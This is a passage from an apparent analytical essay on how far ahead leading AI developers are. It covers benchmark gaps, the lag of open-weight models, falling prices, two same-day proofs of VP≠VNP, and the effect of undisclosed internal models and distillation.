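| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | – |

The gaps differ partly because a freelance project counts only if the whole result is good enough. If every project had 100 steps and one mistake ruined it, a model would need to get about 99.1% of steps right to score 41.3%, and about 98.5% to score 21%, so a small difference in reliability would nearly double the score. The Intelligence Index averages very different tests, including single questions, so the same difference has less effect on it. Its points also have no natural unit, so a score 10% higher doesn't mean a model is 10% more capable.

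Neither gap measures returns to size, because outsiders don't know how large these models are. Price doesn't show which is larger, since Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Some of Fable's lead may also come from working longer. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model wrote 275 million tokens to complete the index, nearly four times as many as the median model, at a cost of $26.54 per task.

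We can roughly convert the lead on the Remote Labor Index into time. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. A rise to 41.3% in about 13 months means the score doubled roughly every three months, so a twofold lead equals about three months of progress. But Anthropic's comparison was with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released a better model eight days later.

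A company's lead is usually near its largest on the day it releases a new model. On the Intelligence Index, Anthropic's best score was one point above OpenAI's on 27 October and eight points above it after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. By 17 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored five points higher than its predecessor, which reduced Anthropic's lead to three points.

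How the companies rank depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but found it weak at software engineering. No company leads in every field, though one could still dominate a single field.

Meta is further behind, although it is one of the largest buyers of AI hardware. Its Muse Wonder model scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can now download. This score doesn't cover Meta's stronger version, Muse Wonder Full.

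### Models that anyone can download

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its developer publishes the weights. One company can therefore keep a published ability to itself only until open-weight models match the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open model had beaten Kimi's score by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

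Other researchers find longer lags, which vary with the ability they test. Epoch AI measures the lag with its general capability index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of that index for computer security. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of task that models can complete. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives AISI's estimate for hacking.

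| Ability tested | Measured by | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking | AISI | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Length of task | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Assembling furniture from photos | Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Hacking | Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| General | Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months |

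The table is not good evidence that the lag is growing, because most of its longer lags are for particular skills. Raschka's figures for earlier releases also show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. However, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025.

The gap doesn't seem to be disappearing either. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a line through Intelligence Index scores and predicted that open models would catch up on that date. On that day, Raschka found them three months behind on a related index. Dborin hadn't taken the forecast too seriously, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months.

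Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on the private ones. In October, Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding harder tests and raising the share with private questions or answers to 60%. The revision widened the gap between open and closed models from 3 points to 12.

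Easy tests also hide gaps, because every good model scores close to the maximum. In September, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known science test, because the best models had reached its ceiling. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of tests for models of every age, since each test suits the period in which it was made.

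A steady lag in months can also mean a growing gap in ability. If the leaders start improving twice as fast, as METR found at Anthropic, a model that stays four months behind misses twice as much progress. Epoch AI's two estimates of this gap rose from 7 points to 8. Three to seven months is also close to 0.3 years (about three and a half months), the low end of the lead that Kokotajlo once thought sufficient. But the leader would have that long only against open models, and its closest competitor may be just weeks behind.

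Epoch AI's data also show that a follower may need much less compute than a leader. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on the general index after about 5.8 × 10^24 training operations. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.4 after an estimated 5 × 10^26, about 86 times as many. By the scaling law for loss, 86 times the compute should roughly halve the avoidable loss, so Moonshot must have made up the difference with better methods or data. Epoch AI labels the Grok estimate speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Moonshot caught up in under seven months with about a ninth of the compute.

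Some abilities are dangerous even in a model that is months behind the leading ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The leading companies were six or seven months ahead in hacking at the time, but they were not the only ones with this ability.

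### Falling prices

An ability also spreads as it becomes cheaper. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that matches Epoch AI's 5 to 10 times a year, and another that the price of a fixed test score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two.

By the paper's conservative estimate, better hardware and methods reduce the compute cost of a fixed task about fourfold a year. Prices have fallen faster than that, partly because companies compete on price. A leader with no close rivals could keep more of the savings, so an ability might spread more slowly if one company pulled far ahead.

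Falling prices don't always mean that rivals are catching up, because a company can make its own models' abilities cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matches the company's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 61, while the company's more expensive Fable 5 scored 60. But the same article gives a score of 57 for Kimi K3, so a competitor's open model was close behind.

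Genewein and colleagues add that cheap access to older AI abilities may not help in a contest. A company defending its network against the newest AI, for example, can't rely on last year's model.

### One theorem, two proofs, four hours

Mathematics is a useful check on these comparisons because a correct proof doesn't depend on the choice of scoring scale. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. That month it also published a faster way to multiply large matrices, and in November Andreas Maier reported that outside researchers had proved the result again. Their work shows how quickly knowledge spreads after publication, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's lead, since the researchers already knew the answer and could read how OpenAI had reached it.

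A better test came on 23 November, when two companies proved the same theorem, a 1979 conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant known as VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both take every possible way of choosing one number from each row and column, and multiply the chosen numbers together. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. The determinant can be computed quickly, but Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's width. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the proof the year's most important result in the field so far.

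Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Anthropic released its proof first and OpenAI followed later that day. The interval was 3 hours and 47 minutes, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The proofs don't give the same result. For a grid of width *n*, they show that the number of operations must grow at least roughly as fast as

Anthropic: 2^((log n)^(4/3))

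OpenAI: 2^((log n)^(5/4))

Anthropic and OpenAI announced proofs of VP≠VNP on the same day, and Anthropic's gives the stronger bound. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. If OpenAI had copied Anthropic's proof that afternoon, it would probably have published the stronger bound, so it seems to have found its own proof.

The four hours between the two publications aren't a reliable measure of Anthropic's lead. If each company had been equally likely to publish at any moment in the same six months, the chance that they would publish within four hours of each other would have been less than 1 in 500. More likely, OpenAI had a proof ready, or nearly ready, and released it when Anthropic's appeared. Either company could have found its proof days or weeks before the other. But by the evening of 23 November, both had solved a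 problem that had been open for 47 years.

OpenAI and Anthropic also both produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Each has major results of its own, such as OpenAI's on unit distances and Anthropic's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which came shortly before the VP ≠ VNP result. This is roughly what we would expect from two companies of similar ability working through different lists of problems. It is weaker evidence of how far behind the other developers are.

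### If the leader goes quiet

Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP with an internal research version of Claude that the public couldn't use. Raschka likewise warns that developers may reach a score privately long before they release a model. The real lead is

real lead = time between releases + time the leader waited − time the rival waited

Suppose an open model is released three months after a closed model and matches its performance. If the closed model's developer tested it privately for four months before release and the open model's developer tested its own for one, the real lead was six months. If both tested for equally long, the real lead was three months, the same as the gap between the release dates. Companies rarely say when a model first reached a given level, so outsiders usually can't correct for this.

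Copying makes it even harder to apply the past record to a leader that hides its best model. When a company sells access to a model, its rivals can train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. If followers depend heavily on distillation, a lag of three or four months measures how quickly they can imitate a model they have access to, and the lag would grow if the leader stopped selling access. Imitation might also explain why open models do worse on private tests, though training on the public tests would have the same effect. Nobody has measured how much of the catching up comes from distillation or from training on public tests.

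Hanson's point about income applies here too. A company that withdraws its best model loses the sales that pay for its next one, unless investors or a government make up the difference. Suppose the loss keeps its training compute flat for six months while its rivals' compute grows at the usual fivefold a year. Their compute would grow by a factor of 2.2, so a company that began with twice as much as its rivals would end with less. To come out ahead, it would have to gain more than it lost by withdrawing the model, perhaps by using the model to speed up its own research.
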